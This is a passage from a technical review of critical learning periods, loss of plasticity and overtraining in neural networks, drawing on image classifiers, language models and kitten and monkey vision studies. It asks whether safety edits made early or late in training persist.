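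The clearer separation that early safety data produce could also give researchers a better direction to steer or ablate when editing features. Sam and colleagues measured this separation only in finished base models and instruction-tuned ones, so we don't know how early in pretraining such a direction becomes usable. Researchers could find out by running the same probes on intermediate checkpoints. They could then apply the same steering intervention to models that started safety data at different times and compare how long it lasts in each.

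*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that these timing effects might resemble critical periods in vision networks. However, studies of critical periods usually end the early experience and continue training without it, whereas in Sam and colleagues' runs the safety data stayed in until pretraining ended.

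## Experiments on critical periods in artificial networks

The idea that early training can permanently affect an artificial network comes mostly from work on image classifiers. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) simulated cataracts by training a network on blurred pictures before switching to clear ones. If the blur lasted too long, the network never caught up with one trained on clear pictures from the start. The design imitates experiments in which researchers covered a kitten's eye for part of its early life.

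### Blurred pictures

The network sorted 32×32-pixel photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Training began with t₀ epochs on blurred pictures, which had been shrunk to 8×8 pixels and enlarged again, and continued for another 160 epochs on clear pictures. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy dropped sharply, and the network made up to three times as many errors as one trained only on clear pictures.

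To separate the effect of when the blur started from the effect of how long it lasted, they also blurred the pictures for 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The harm was greatest when the blur started around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly. Blur that started much later did little or no lasting harm.

Some deficits did no lasting harm at any point. Networks that began on upside-down pictures, or with shuffled class labels, soon recovered on normal data. Upside-down pictures have much the same edges and textures as ordinary ones, and shuffled labels only require a correction near the output. Replacing every picture with random noise did some lasting harm, but less than blur, even though noise contains no information about the pictures. Achille and colleagues think blur is worse because it teaches the network that pictures have no fine detail. After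 a long period of blur, the first layer still lacked filters for fine detail at the end of training.

The learning rate complicates the main result because it fell by 3% per epoch. Every network was trained for 160 epochs on clear images, but if the first 60 epochs used blurred images, the learning rates over the clear epochs summed to only 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%, of the control's total. The researchers still found a critical period with a constant learning rate, though it was longer. But that rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting value, so it may have been too low for a full recovery.

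Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the main experiment but reset the learning rate to its starting value when the blur ended, which closed most of the gap. Restarting at a lower rate helped less, and restarting below the scheduled rate widened the gap. The reset also removed all the harm from first training on only 1,000 clean pictures. Much of the damage that looked permanent in 2017 therefore seems to have come from a low learning rate during recovery. Language model developers often raise the learning rate again at the start of a new training stage, as Tice and colleagues did for midtraining.

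A reset may not repair everything. Pawlak also corrupted pictures from only some classes, which is closer to a safety edit because it affects one part of what the network learns. The networks often mistook pictures from clean classes for the corrupted ones, even when overall accuracy stayed high. According to Pawlak, changing the learning rate had less effect on these errors.

### Fisher information

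Achille and colleagues looked for a measurement that would show when a network is sensitive to a deficit. They used Fisher information, which measures how much a network's predictions change when its weights change slightly. If p_w(y|x) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to label y for picture x, the Fisher information matrix is

F = E[∇_w log p_w(y|x) ∇_w log p_w(y|x)ᵀ]

where the average runs over the training pictures and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. A small change δw in the weights alters the predictions by an amount roughly proportional to δwᵀFδw. The full matrix is too large to compute, so the researchers used the sum of its diagonal entries:

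tr(F) = E[‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖²]

During normal training, this number rose steeply and then fell, while accuracy continued to improve slowly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell at about the same time. The researchers interpret the rise as memorisation and the fall as the removal of redundant connections, after which the network can no longer easily reorganise itself.

Part of the fall may simply be due to the network becoming more confident, which can lower Fisher information even if the network has discarded nothing. For example, take a network with a single weight w and an input of 1, which predicts "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

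A network trained on clear pictures had most of its Fisher information in the middle layers, whereas one that saw blurred pictures until epoch 100 had most of it in the top layers. The information moved back towards the middle layers if the blur ended early, but its distribution barely changed if the blur ended late, so the network continued to rely on a solution that suited blurred pictures.

### Regularisation applied early or late

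Blur changes the data, but weight decay changes only the training procedure, so it is a closer analogue of a temporary safety edit. It is a form of regularisation, meaning a technique that helps a network do well on new examples. At each step it shrinks every weight slightly, in addition to the usual gradient update:

w ← w − ηλw

In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) switched weight decay on and off at different points in 200-epoch training runs on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with weight decay for only the first 100 epochs ended up about as accurate as those trained with it throughout. Networks trained with it only from epoch 50 to the end misclassified 7% of test images, compared with 5% for those trained with it throughout, and did no better than networks trained without it.

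They then applied weight decay for 50 epochs at a time. The last column below gives the summed learning rate in each window, calculated from their learning-rate schedule. This sum also measures the dose of weight decay, because weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate.

| Epochs with weight decay | Gain in test accuracy over no weight decay | Summed learning rate, relative to the first window |
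|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 1.92 points | 100% |
| 25–75 | 1.39 points | 47% |
| 50–100 | 0.24 points | 22% |

The windows are equally long, but the earliest has more than four times the dose (summed learning rate) of the latest. The first 50 epochs contain 78% of the run's total. The survival test is also milder than it looks, since less than 5% of the total remains after epoch 100. Dose probably isn't the full explanation, because the dose roughly halves between the second and third windows while the gain falls to about a sixth. The pattern was similar when the learning rate stayed constant for 60 epochs at a time. A run with one constant rate throughout could have settled the question, but the networks trained too poorly for a conclusive result.

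Timing mattered much less for data augmentation, in which the network trains on randomly cropped and mirrored versions of the pictures. Fifty epochs of augmentation helped about equally whenever they occurred. Networks that stopped using weight decay before the sensitive period ended finished in different regions of weight space, while networks trained with augmentation all finished in a similar region.

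The benefit of early weight decay could last because later training did not oppose it. All the networks reached a training loss of nearly zero, with or without regularisation. After the researchers switched off weight decay, the weights kept moving, but only between solutions that fitted the training data equally well. In Fel and colleagues' two-layer model, by contrast, later training opposed the ablation. A safety edit should behave more like early weight decay if the network can fit the training data equally well with or without the unwanted feature.

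These results also weaken the case for using Fisher information to decide when to intervene. Across Golatkar and colleagues' networks, peak Fisher information correlated strongly with better test accuracy (0.92), while its final value was a poor predictor (0.29). In the blur experiments, by contrast, higher Fisher information had accompanied worse performance.

### Competition between pathways

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) removed most possible causes of a critical period. Their networks had no nonlinear units that could stop responding, and the learning rate was constant. Early disturbances still had lasting effects, which depended on the networks' depth and the structure of the data.

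In one model, two pathways, a and b, process the same input, and the network adds their outputs. Suppose the data contain a feature of strength S, of which the pathways supply K_a and K_b. If each pathway multiplies D equal weights together, gradient descent changes the contribution of pathway a at the rate

dK_a/dt = D K_a^(2−2/D) (S − K_a − K_b)

and that of b at the corresponding rate. The bracket is the remaining error, which is the same for both pathways. The factor before it depends on how much a pathway already contributes, so in a deep network the leader learns faster.

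Suppose that S is 1, both pathways start at 0.01, and the researchers stop b from learning until a has reached 0.1. After they release b, the pathways share the rest of the feature as follows:

| Depth | Final contribution of a | Final contribution of b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.984 | 0.016 |

At depth 1, both pathways grow at the same rate, so pathway a keeps only its original lead of 0.09. At depth 2, the ratio of a to b stays at 10 to 1. At depth 4, the ratio grows to about 60 to 1, and pathway b learns almost nothing, even though 89% of the feature was still unlearned when the researchers released it.

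Kleinman and colleagues found the same pattern in a network with four layers per pathway. When they blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature. A block of the same length starting at epoch 400 affected only the features that the network had not yet learned, and one starting at epoch 750 had almost no effect. The late result is unsurprising, because the block stopped the pathway's weights from changing but left its output in place, and by then the network had learned the task, so neither pathway had any error to learn from.

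In all these cases the two contributions still add up to S, so the network behaves the same way. The early block permanently changed *where* the network represents a feature, but not whether it uses the feature. Temporarily blocking one direction could likewise shift the representation of an unwanted trait elsewhere in the network. The edit might then appear to have stuck when measured with a probe fitted to the blocked direction, even though the trait remained.

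A second model did show lasting harm to performance. A deep linear network had to fill in a 100×100 table of numbers from 2,000 known entries. The table had rank 5, meaning it could be built from five underlying patterns. When the network first trained for a long time on a rank-10 table, it later fitted the known entries of the rank-5 table but filled in the missing ones badly. Early training on a rank-2 table did no harm. Nor did early training on the rank-10 table when the researchers supplied 3,000 or 4,000 known entries for both tables.

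Many different tables fit 2,000 entries, so the network's earlier training can determine which one it learns, but far fewer tables fit 4,000. The foundation and data hypotheses may therefore apply under different conditions, with early training having lasting effects on whatever the later data don't determine.

### Locating the end of the window

Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, tried to identify the end of a critical period during a single training run. They first found it by brute force, training 200 versions of an image classifier for 200 epochs each. Each version started with three randomly altered copies of every picture per epoch and switched to one copy at a different epoch. Extra copies up to epoch 24 gave nearly the full benefit, although the most accurate networks were trained with them until at least epoch 60.

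The learning rate stayed constant until epoch 100, and about three quarters of a normal run's summed learning rate comes after epoch 24, so the objection about dose applies less to this result than to that of Golatkar and colleagues. However, the full benefit of the extra copies was only about one percentage point, so small differences between runs could move the apparent cut-off.

To find the cut-off without training 200 networks, the researchers measured how far the weights had turned from their random starting values θ⁰:

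1 − (θ⁰·θⁱ)/(‖θ⁰‖‖θⁱ‖)

where θⁱ stands for the weights at epoch i. This distance grows quickly at first and then levels off. They rescaled the curve so that both axes ran from 0 to 1, and placed the end of the period where its slope over five epochs fell below 45 degrees. This also gave epoch 24. Dropping the extra copies at the predicted point then cost a larger classifier 0.32 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.36 on the harder CIFAR-100, and improved accuracy by 1.02 points on satellite images.

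Late training also mattered. In another experiment, the group cut the data to 1% after the critical period. Restoring the full data for only the last of the 200 epochs raised accuracy by up to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100. A network can therefore still change a great deal in one epoch after its critical period has ended.

It is unclear where such a window would fall in a language model. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites a description of Pythia's training in which a "critical learning phase" runs from about step 10,000 to step 100,000. Here the term means the period when most benchmark scores improve, not one in which tests showed that a temporary change does lasting harm. The phase also begins well after step 1,000, the point that Stecher and colleagues compared to a critical period.

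### Learning a second language

Language models offer a more direct test of whether critical periods arise from learning alone. People usually learn a second language less well if they start after childhood, and adults rarely forget their first language entirely. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, looked for both effects in GPT-2 (137 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million).

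In one experiment, some models trained on English alternating with German or Finnish from the beginning, while others began English after they had finished training on the first language. Both groups received the same amount of English, but the models that began it later ended up as good at it or better. When English was the first language instead, models quickly lost it after switching to the second. Extending the training on the first language from 6 to 48 passes through the data didn't prevent this forgetting.

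The comparison somewhat favours the late starters, which could overwrite their first language while the other models had to maintain two. When the later data included the first language, GPT-2 got worse at English but RoBERTa got better. The late starters also began the second language with a new optimiser, which may have helped in the same way as Pawlak's reset.

Both human effects appeared once the researchers deliberately made the models less plastic. They used elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the first language. Apart from constant factors, the loss becomes

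L = L₂ + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L₂ is the loss on the second language, θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of training on the first, and Fᵢ is that weight's Fisher information. The models then kept more of their first language and learned English less well. Keeping the first language at full strength made the loss on the second about 1.5 nats worse. Developers could try to protect an early safety edit with the same kind of penalty, but they would need to check how much it limited later learning.

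Speech models gave a similar result. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, began second-language training from ten different checkpoints and trained each model for 120,000 more steps. Models that started the second language later were generally as good or better at telling English sounds apart. Models that had trained longer on a first language lost more of it after the switch, the opposite of what a critical period would produce.

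### Tests from 2026

A model may retain more of its first language than its accuracy on that language shows. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched completely to another, as happens when a child is adopted abroad. They let the learning rate warm up but never decay, so a falling rate couldn't protect the early learning.

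After 4,000 updates on French, a model that had started with German predicted German text with 25.9% accuracy, about the same as with scrambled audio (25.4%). By the end, its French was almost identical to that of a model trained only on French (93.6% and 93.7%). Yet it relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model needed to learn it. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a model that had started with English, so simply having learned another language before French doesn't explain the advantage.

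The traces of German were mainly in the lowest four of the encoder's twelve layers. Swapping those layers with the French-only model's reduced the advantage more than swapping higher layers did. On average, the trace was largest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language, then began to shrink with longer exposure. The German did not stick by the definition used here, because the behaviour disappeared. But a trait that a model learns early and later loses might also leave traces that help it return.

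The largest of these experiments does report lasting harm from early data. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, some models trained on English and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. For the second half, all the models trained on a mixture that was three-quarters English. At all three sizes, the models that did not start with English had a higher final loss on English, even though the learning rate was constant after a short warm-up.

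However, the models that started with English saw it in 87.5% of their updates, compared with 37.5% for the others. The researchers consider each half long enough for the models to largely converge, which would make the difference in exposure less important. But Constantinescu and colleagues matched the amount of English and found that models did no worse when they started it late, so exposure may explain much of the gap.

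In small image classifiers, Harwani and Zheng found that early training on random labels did lasting harm to narrow networks but almost none to wide ones. Narrow networks reused more of the units that had responded to the early data. The harm remained even though the networks had mostly forgotten the random labels. If this carries over to language models, the lasting effect of an early intervention should depend on how much spare capacity a model has.

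There are still few direct tests. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (2026) describes itself as an exploration of critical periods, but it did not vary when the second language began. It also used a two-layer model, a single random seed and 2,490 sentences per language.

### From deficits to safety edits

Blur and ablation both temporarily keep a network from using a feature, but only blur removes it from the data. A network trained on blurred pictures can't learn fine detail until the blur ends, whereas a network with an ablated feature may re-encode it before the ablation ends. To have the same effect as blur, an edit would have to block every way the network could encode the feature. The penalty on grammatical attention in BERT came closer to this because it covered every attention head.

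Permanent damage is also a poor guide to whether a beneficial change would last. The blurred networks failed to acquire a skill, so their results are most relevant to edits meant to stop a model from acquiring an unwanted capability. Many safety changes instead add something the model must keep, such as a habit of refusing harmful requests. Early learning often did not last in these experiments, as the forgotten first languages show.

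In *Natural Ungrokking*, a small model learned to follow a girl's name with "she". It scored 94% by step 925 but fell to near zero by step 3,500 or soon after, although the data hadn't changed. The more common "he" had displaced the rule. In a different set of texts where the rule normally survived, replacing "she" with "he" after girls' names destroyed it in all three runs. But adding supporting examples to the original data didn't bring it back, even at three times the density that sustained it in the other texts. Some changes may therefore be much easier to make permanent than their opposites.

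Whether an effect lasts also depends on the kind of feature. The lasting effects in vision and speech were mostly in low-level features that later layers depend on, such as filters for fine detail. Networks recovered easily from training on upside-down pictures or shuffled labels. Refusal and sycophancy depend on the meaning of a whole request, so they are probably more like shuffled labels than blur. If so, later training could change them without rebuilding the layers below.

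## Measurements of how networks lose the ability to learn

The language and speech models in the critical-period experiments learned a second language well, even after long training on a first. But with enough training, many networks gradually get worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. For example, a speech model trained on German and then French shows forgetting if it can no longer transcribe German, and loss of plasticity if it learns French more slowly than an untrained model would.

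A network that has lost plasticity should be hard to edit late in training, but any edit that succeeds should also be hard for later training to overwrite. If a network forgets easily, it would lose the edit quickly.

### Long sequences of tasks

Ash and Adams described an early version of the problem in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019). Their training data arrived in chunks, and after each chunk they either kept training the existing network or started again from random weights, using all the data so far in both cases. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) reports that the network that kept training did significantly worse. Ash and Adams's remedy, shrink and perturb, scales the old weights down and adds a little random noise before training resumes. Lee and colleagues later did much the same to unlearned models before distillation.

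In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin and colleagues found that an agent's earliest experience can harm its later learning, an effect they named primacy bias. To counter it, they periodically reset parts of the network. Resets helped on a wide range of tasks, and where there was no primacy bias, the agent regained its previous performance within a few thousand steps. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that loss of plasticity could cause primacy bias, but points out that the earlier studies hadn't directly demonstrated loss of plasticity in continual learning.

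*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) measured how networks lose the ability to learn by training them on thousands of tasks of equal difficulty. In each task, a network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images to learn to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear classifier or worse at every learning rate shown.

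In another experiment, the group trained a network on five classes of pictures, then added five at a time up to 100, while still training it on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. The group reset the learning rate to its starting value with each new set of classes, so a decaying rate can't explain the decline.

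A simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning lost plasticity even though its task never changed. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every episode. This may have happened because an agent's behaviour changes the data it learns from, even when the task is fixed.

The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, resets the least useful units one at a time during ordinary training. It tracks each unit's utility u from its output h and its outgoing weights w:

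u ← 0.99u + 0.01|h| Σ|w|

Resetting a unit gives it random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so it adds nothing to the network's output until training changes those outgoing weights. In the 100-class experiment, resets replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates, and the network no longer lost plasticity.

The same procedure might help the effect of a temporary ablation last. In the two-layer example, the ablated unit kept its old weights, so the feature returned as soon as the ablation ended. If u were computed from the ablated output, that unit's utility would fall towards zero and the algorithm would eventually reset it. This is only a guess from the formula, and the procedure would be harder to apply to features spread over many units.

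Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. A language model goes through only a few training stages, so their results don't show that the model would be hard to edit by the last stage.

### Proposed causes

Dohare and colleagues also trained networks on 800 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels in a different order. Three things changed as the networks got worse at learning:

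- Up to 25% of the units died, meaning that they output zero for every image. No gradient passes through a dead unit, so its incoming weights stop changing.
- The average weight grew, which can make the loss surface more uneven and gradient descent slower.
- The effective rank of the layers fell. This number is high when the units of a layer vary independently and close to one when they all carry the same information.

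Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, tested whether any of these plausible causes explains why learning slows. They trained 128 reinforcement-learning agents on simple image-based tasks. To measure plasticity, they regularly copied each network and tested how well the copy learned random new targets in 2,000 steps. Weight size, the number of dead units, and the rank of the features and of the weights each increased with plasticity in one task and decreased with it in another. They concluded that none of these is a reliable cause.

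They found better support for a sharper loss surface, where small changes to the weights change the loss a lot. In one test, ordinary training and random steps of the same size both made the surface sharper, but the largest curvatures grew much faster under ordinary training. Older networks also learned the new targets more slowly, but their loss did not level off at a higher value, so their training seemed to have slowed rather than stalled.

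The 2023 test by Lyle, Zheng and colleagues may have been too strict, because a factor can contribute to plasticity loss without correlating with it in every setting. Their 2024 paper, *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, gives an example. Large weights can slow learning, but a network whose units are all dead gets no gradient, so its weights stop growing when its plasticity is lowest. The researchers now think that several independent mechanisms cause plasticity loss, including a few newly identified ones. Some units stay active but respond almost linearly, which makes the network less expressive. In regression, targets with a large average value also reduce plasticity, even if the task never changes.

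No single remedy was enough, but combining layer normalisation (which rescales each layer's inputs to its units) with a penalty on large weights worked in every classification problem tested. Networks with both tended to improve over 20 successive tasks. In reinforcement learning the penalty interfered with learning, so those experiments used layer normalisation alone, with modest gains. Dohare and colleagues found that a different kind of normalisation made plasticity loss worse.

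Sudden changes did more harm than gradual ones. Lyle and colleagues replaced the labels of a picture dataset with random ones, some at a time, keeping the total number of replacements the same. Replacing 1% at a time did little damage, while larger fractions did progressively more. Their 2023 experiments suggest one reason. The optimiser Adam divides a running average of the gradient, m, by the square root of a running average of its square, v:

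update = αm/(√v + ε)

With the default settings, m adapts much faster than v. If the gradient suddenly becomes 100 times as large, the updates grow to about 6.5 times their usual size within about ten steps. Switching an ablation on or off can also raise the loss abruptly, so fading it in and out may do less unintended damage. The problem should be milder in language models, where v often averages over about 20 steps instead of 1,000. The same jump then makes the updates only about 10% larger than usual.

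### Plasticity in language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in turn, for 5 billion tokens each, and repeated this cycle up to 48 times. The models had 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding embeddings. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. They reset the optimiser for every language and kept the learning rate constant after a warm-up.

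All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest did so immediately after the first cycle, but the 83-million-parameter model kept improving until the seventh. The researchers call the effect relatively small. Practice with other languages at first made the largest model more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese.

They fitted a formula for when the decline begins, with T for the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P for the number of parameters:

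T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

The formula gives about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Olmo 3 7B, with 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, would finish before its decline began. These estimates are for models much larger than those tested, and the formula fits some of the small models poorly. It predicts when learning stops getting easier, which happens long before learning becomes harder than it was at the start.

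Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the eight languages were mixed throughout, so the loss doesn't require abrupt switches between languages. As in the earlier work, no single cause explained the losses. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity with no such increase in inactive units after the fifth cycle.

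In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that language models draw on a narrower range of their internal memory as pretraining goes on. Over the same period, the models get worse at both acquiring and retaining new facts. If edits behave like facts, a late edit would be harder to make and no more durable.

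### Overtraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from OLMo 1B's pretraining to follow instructions. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one at 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Its scores were roughly level with those of the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion. They call this decline catastrophic overtraining. It didn't appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model within 3 trillion tokens.

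Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. At first, the improvement from extra pretraining outweighs the extra damage, but eventually the damage grows faster.

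They show how this can happen in a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Let σ be the strength of the next feature, d the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. Learning that feature changes the loss of the noisy network by about

(2dγ² − σ)σ

Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but the noise then damages that feature too, which raises the loss by 2dγ²σ. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.5 overall, while learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Without noise, learning either would lower the loss. Longer pretraining therefore adds features that are useful only if nobody disturbs the weights afterwards.

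Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate reduces the damage, but sometimes the model learns the new task less well. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less degradation from overtraining when the switch to instruction data is gradual, or when some pretraining data stay in the mixture.

### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

The learning rate fell throughout the OLMo run, so later checkpoints had lower learning rates as well as more training tokens. To address this in their small models, Springer and colleagues gave each one its own schedule that ended at zero. This makes the final rates equal, but if the schedules have the same shape, a run 32 times as long still includes 32 times as many updates below any given rate.

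Low rates could make a model more sensitive by letting it settle in sharper parts of the loss surface. For a single weight w and the loss ½κw², where κ is the curvature, each update is

w ← (1 − ηκ)w

If κ is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the weight moves away from it. Training therefore can't settle where the curvature is above 20 when η = 0.1, or above 200 when η = 0.01.

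Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied two open models, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, whose learning rate stays constant for most of pretraining and then drops. Sharpness was flat until the drop and then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, forgetting during fine-tuning and the change in internal representations both jumped at the same point. Both should have risen steadily if the number of pretraining tokens were the main cause.

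Rofin and colleagues say they can't claim causation from public checkpoints, but Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate schedule directly in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Their 1-billion-parameter models were two to three times as sharp with decay as without it. Models trained without decay were worse before fine-tuning but better afterwards. Their advantage over the best schedule with decay was 0.3 points at 1 billion parameters, or 0.7 after 2 trillion tokens, and 1.1 points at 8 billion parameters. These gains are modest, but they are evidence against the usual practice of choosing a schedule by the base model's performance.

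Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, who include Springer and two others from the overtraining study, give a simple estimate of forgetting. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction, the loss rises by about

½‖Δ‖²κ

Forgetting grows in proportion to the curvature and to the square of the distance. In models of up to 150 million parameters, higher peak learning rates and shorter decay phases both reduced forgetting. Sharpness-aware minimisation also reduced it. This method computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which favours flat regions. Using it for only the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary training, cut forgetting under mathematical fine-tuning by 31%. Developers can therefore make a model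 more resistant to forgetting quite late in training.

A network's effective learning rate can also fall while the learning rate setting stays the same. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that normalisation cancels out the size of the weights before it, so only their relative changes affect the output. If those weights double, the gradient halves, and a step of plain gradient descent changes them by a quarter as much in relative terms. This may be one reason why, in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), models pretrained with stronger weight decay gained more from fine-tuning, even if they started out worse.

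### Are late edits harder to make or easier to disturb?

For ordinary language models with a few billion parameters, the evidence for growing sensitivity is stronger than for lost plasticity. The measured loss of plasticity is small, and at these sizes it should begin only after trillions of tokens. Sensitivity rises sharply during the learning-rate decay that most developers use. Ji and colleagues' TinyLlama experiment, in which later checkpoints initially lost their safety training faster, is also consistent with growing sensitivity. Loss of plasticity is a more serious concern when training continues through hundreds of tasks, or in long reinforcement-learning runs like the ant's. In those cases, a late edit could be hard to make and hard to remove.

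But sensitivity doesn't necessarily favour early edits. It depends on the weights from which later training starts, and a customer who fine-tunes a finished model starts from the decayed checkpoint whether the developer edited it early or late. An early edit would survive better only if it was in a part of the network that fine-tuning disturbs less. Watts and colleagues measured the curvature of the pretraining loss, which may not match how sharply a refusal or a suppressed trait responds to the same change in weights.

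A low learning rate can also make it look as if a window for editing has closed. Suppose that each update closes a fraction η of the gap between a model's behaviour and what its current training favours, as in the earlier steering calculation. Ten updates with an edit, followed by ten without it, give these results:

| Learning rate | Effect of the edit after ten updates | Share of that effect left after ten more | Final effect |
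|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 35% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The network is the same in both rows, but at the lower learning rate the edit is harder to make and lasts better, as it would if the network had lost plasticity. If post-training then raises the rate to 0.1, ten more updates remove 65% of what remains of the edit in either row. In a real model, lowering the rate may also have made the weights more sensitive, so the late edit could disappear faster.

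Timing within fine-tuning may also matter. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) perturbed models at different points during fine-tuning and found that, for every pretraining checkpoint tested, earlier perturbations led to a higher loss barrier between the perturbed and unperturbed models. This supports the foundation hypothesis, although a random perturbation that changes the course of training is different from an edit that keeps a particular behaviour.

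The forked design described earlier could measure plasticity by how fast a trait changes while researchers steer each fork, and how easily later training disturbs the edit by how fast the trait changes back afterwards. Researchers could then repeat the test after the learning rate has decayed, with the rate raised back to its earlier value, to see how much of any difference came from the decay.

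## Developmental windows in animals and people

Researchers who study artificial neural networks borrowed the idea of a critical period from research on vision in young animals. In the early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eyelid shut in newborn kittens and tested the eye months later. *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (Wiesel, 1981) explains that they did this partly to learn why children born with cataracts often still see badly after a surgeon removes them. Kittens that spent their first three months with one eye closed were blind in that eye. Most cells in their primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, responded only to the other eye. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect.

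According to *Fast Recovery of the Amblyopic Eye Acuity of Kittens*, closing a kitten's eye has little effect when its eyes first open, at about a week old. The effect peaks at four to five weeks and becomes negligible sometime between four and eight months.

### Closing one eye at different ages

Hubel and Wiesel later repeated the experiment in macaque monkeys. They recorded which eye each cell responded to, and used a radioactive tracer to see how much space each eye's incoming nerve fibres occupied. Each row below describes one or two monkeys:

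| Age when the eye was closed | Length of closure | Change in the cells' responses | Change in the incoming fibres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 18 months | Nearly all respond only to the open eye | Open eye's fibres take over much of the space |
| 10 weeks | 4 months | Strong shift to the open eye | Moderate expansion |
| About 1 year | 12–14 months | Moderate shift | None |
| 6 years | 18 months | None | None |

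The youngest and oldest monkeys each had an eye closed for 18 months, so duration can't explain the difference between them. Few of the network experiments separate the effects of onset and duration this clearly.

Closure had to last longer at older ages to cause a substantial change. Before six weeks of age, a few days was enough. Over the following months it took several weeks, and in the second year it took months.

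Lack of use doesn't explain the damage either. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that after at least a month with one eye closed, over 98% of recorded cells in kittens no longer responded to that eye. But when both eyes had been closed from birth, more than half the cells still responded to both. Wiesel concludes that the two eyes' connections compete, and that closing one eye lets the other win. Giving one pathway a head start had a similar effect in the two-pathway networks of Kleinman and colleagues.

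### When later experience reverses the change

Hubel and Wiesel also tested whether the change would survive experience that opposed it. They opened the closed eye and sewed the other one shut, which forced the monkey to use the eye it had been deprived of:

| First eye closed | Age when the eyes were swapped | Cells' responses months or years later |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 days old | 3 weeks | Nearly all respond to the eye closed first |
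| From 3 days old | 6 weeks | Nearly all respond to the eye closed first |
| From 7 days old | 1 year | Nearly all still respond to the eye that was open first |

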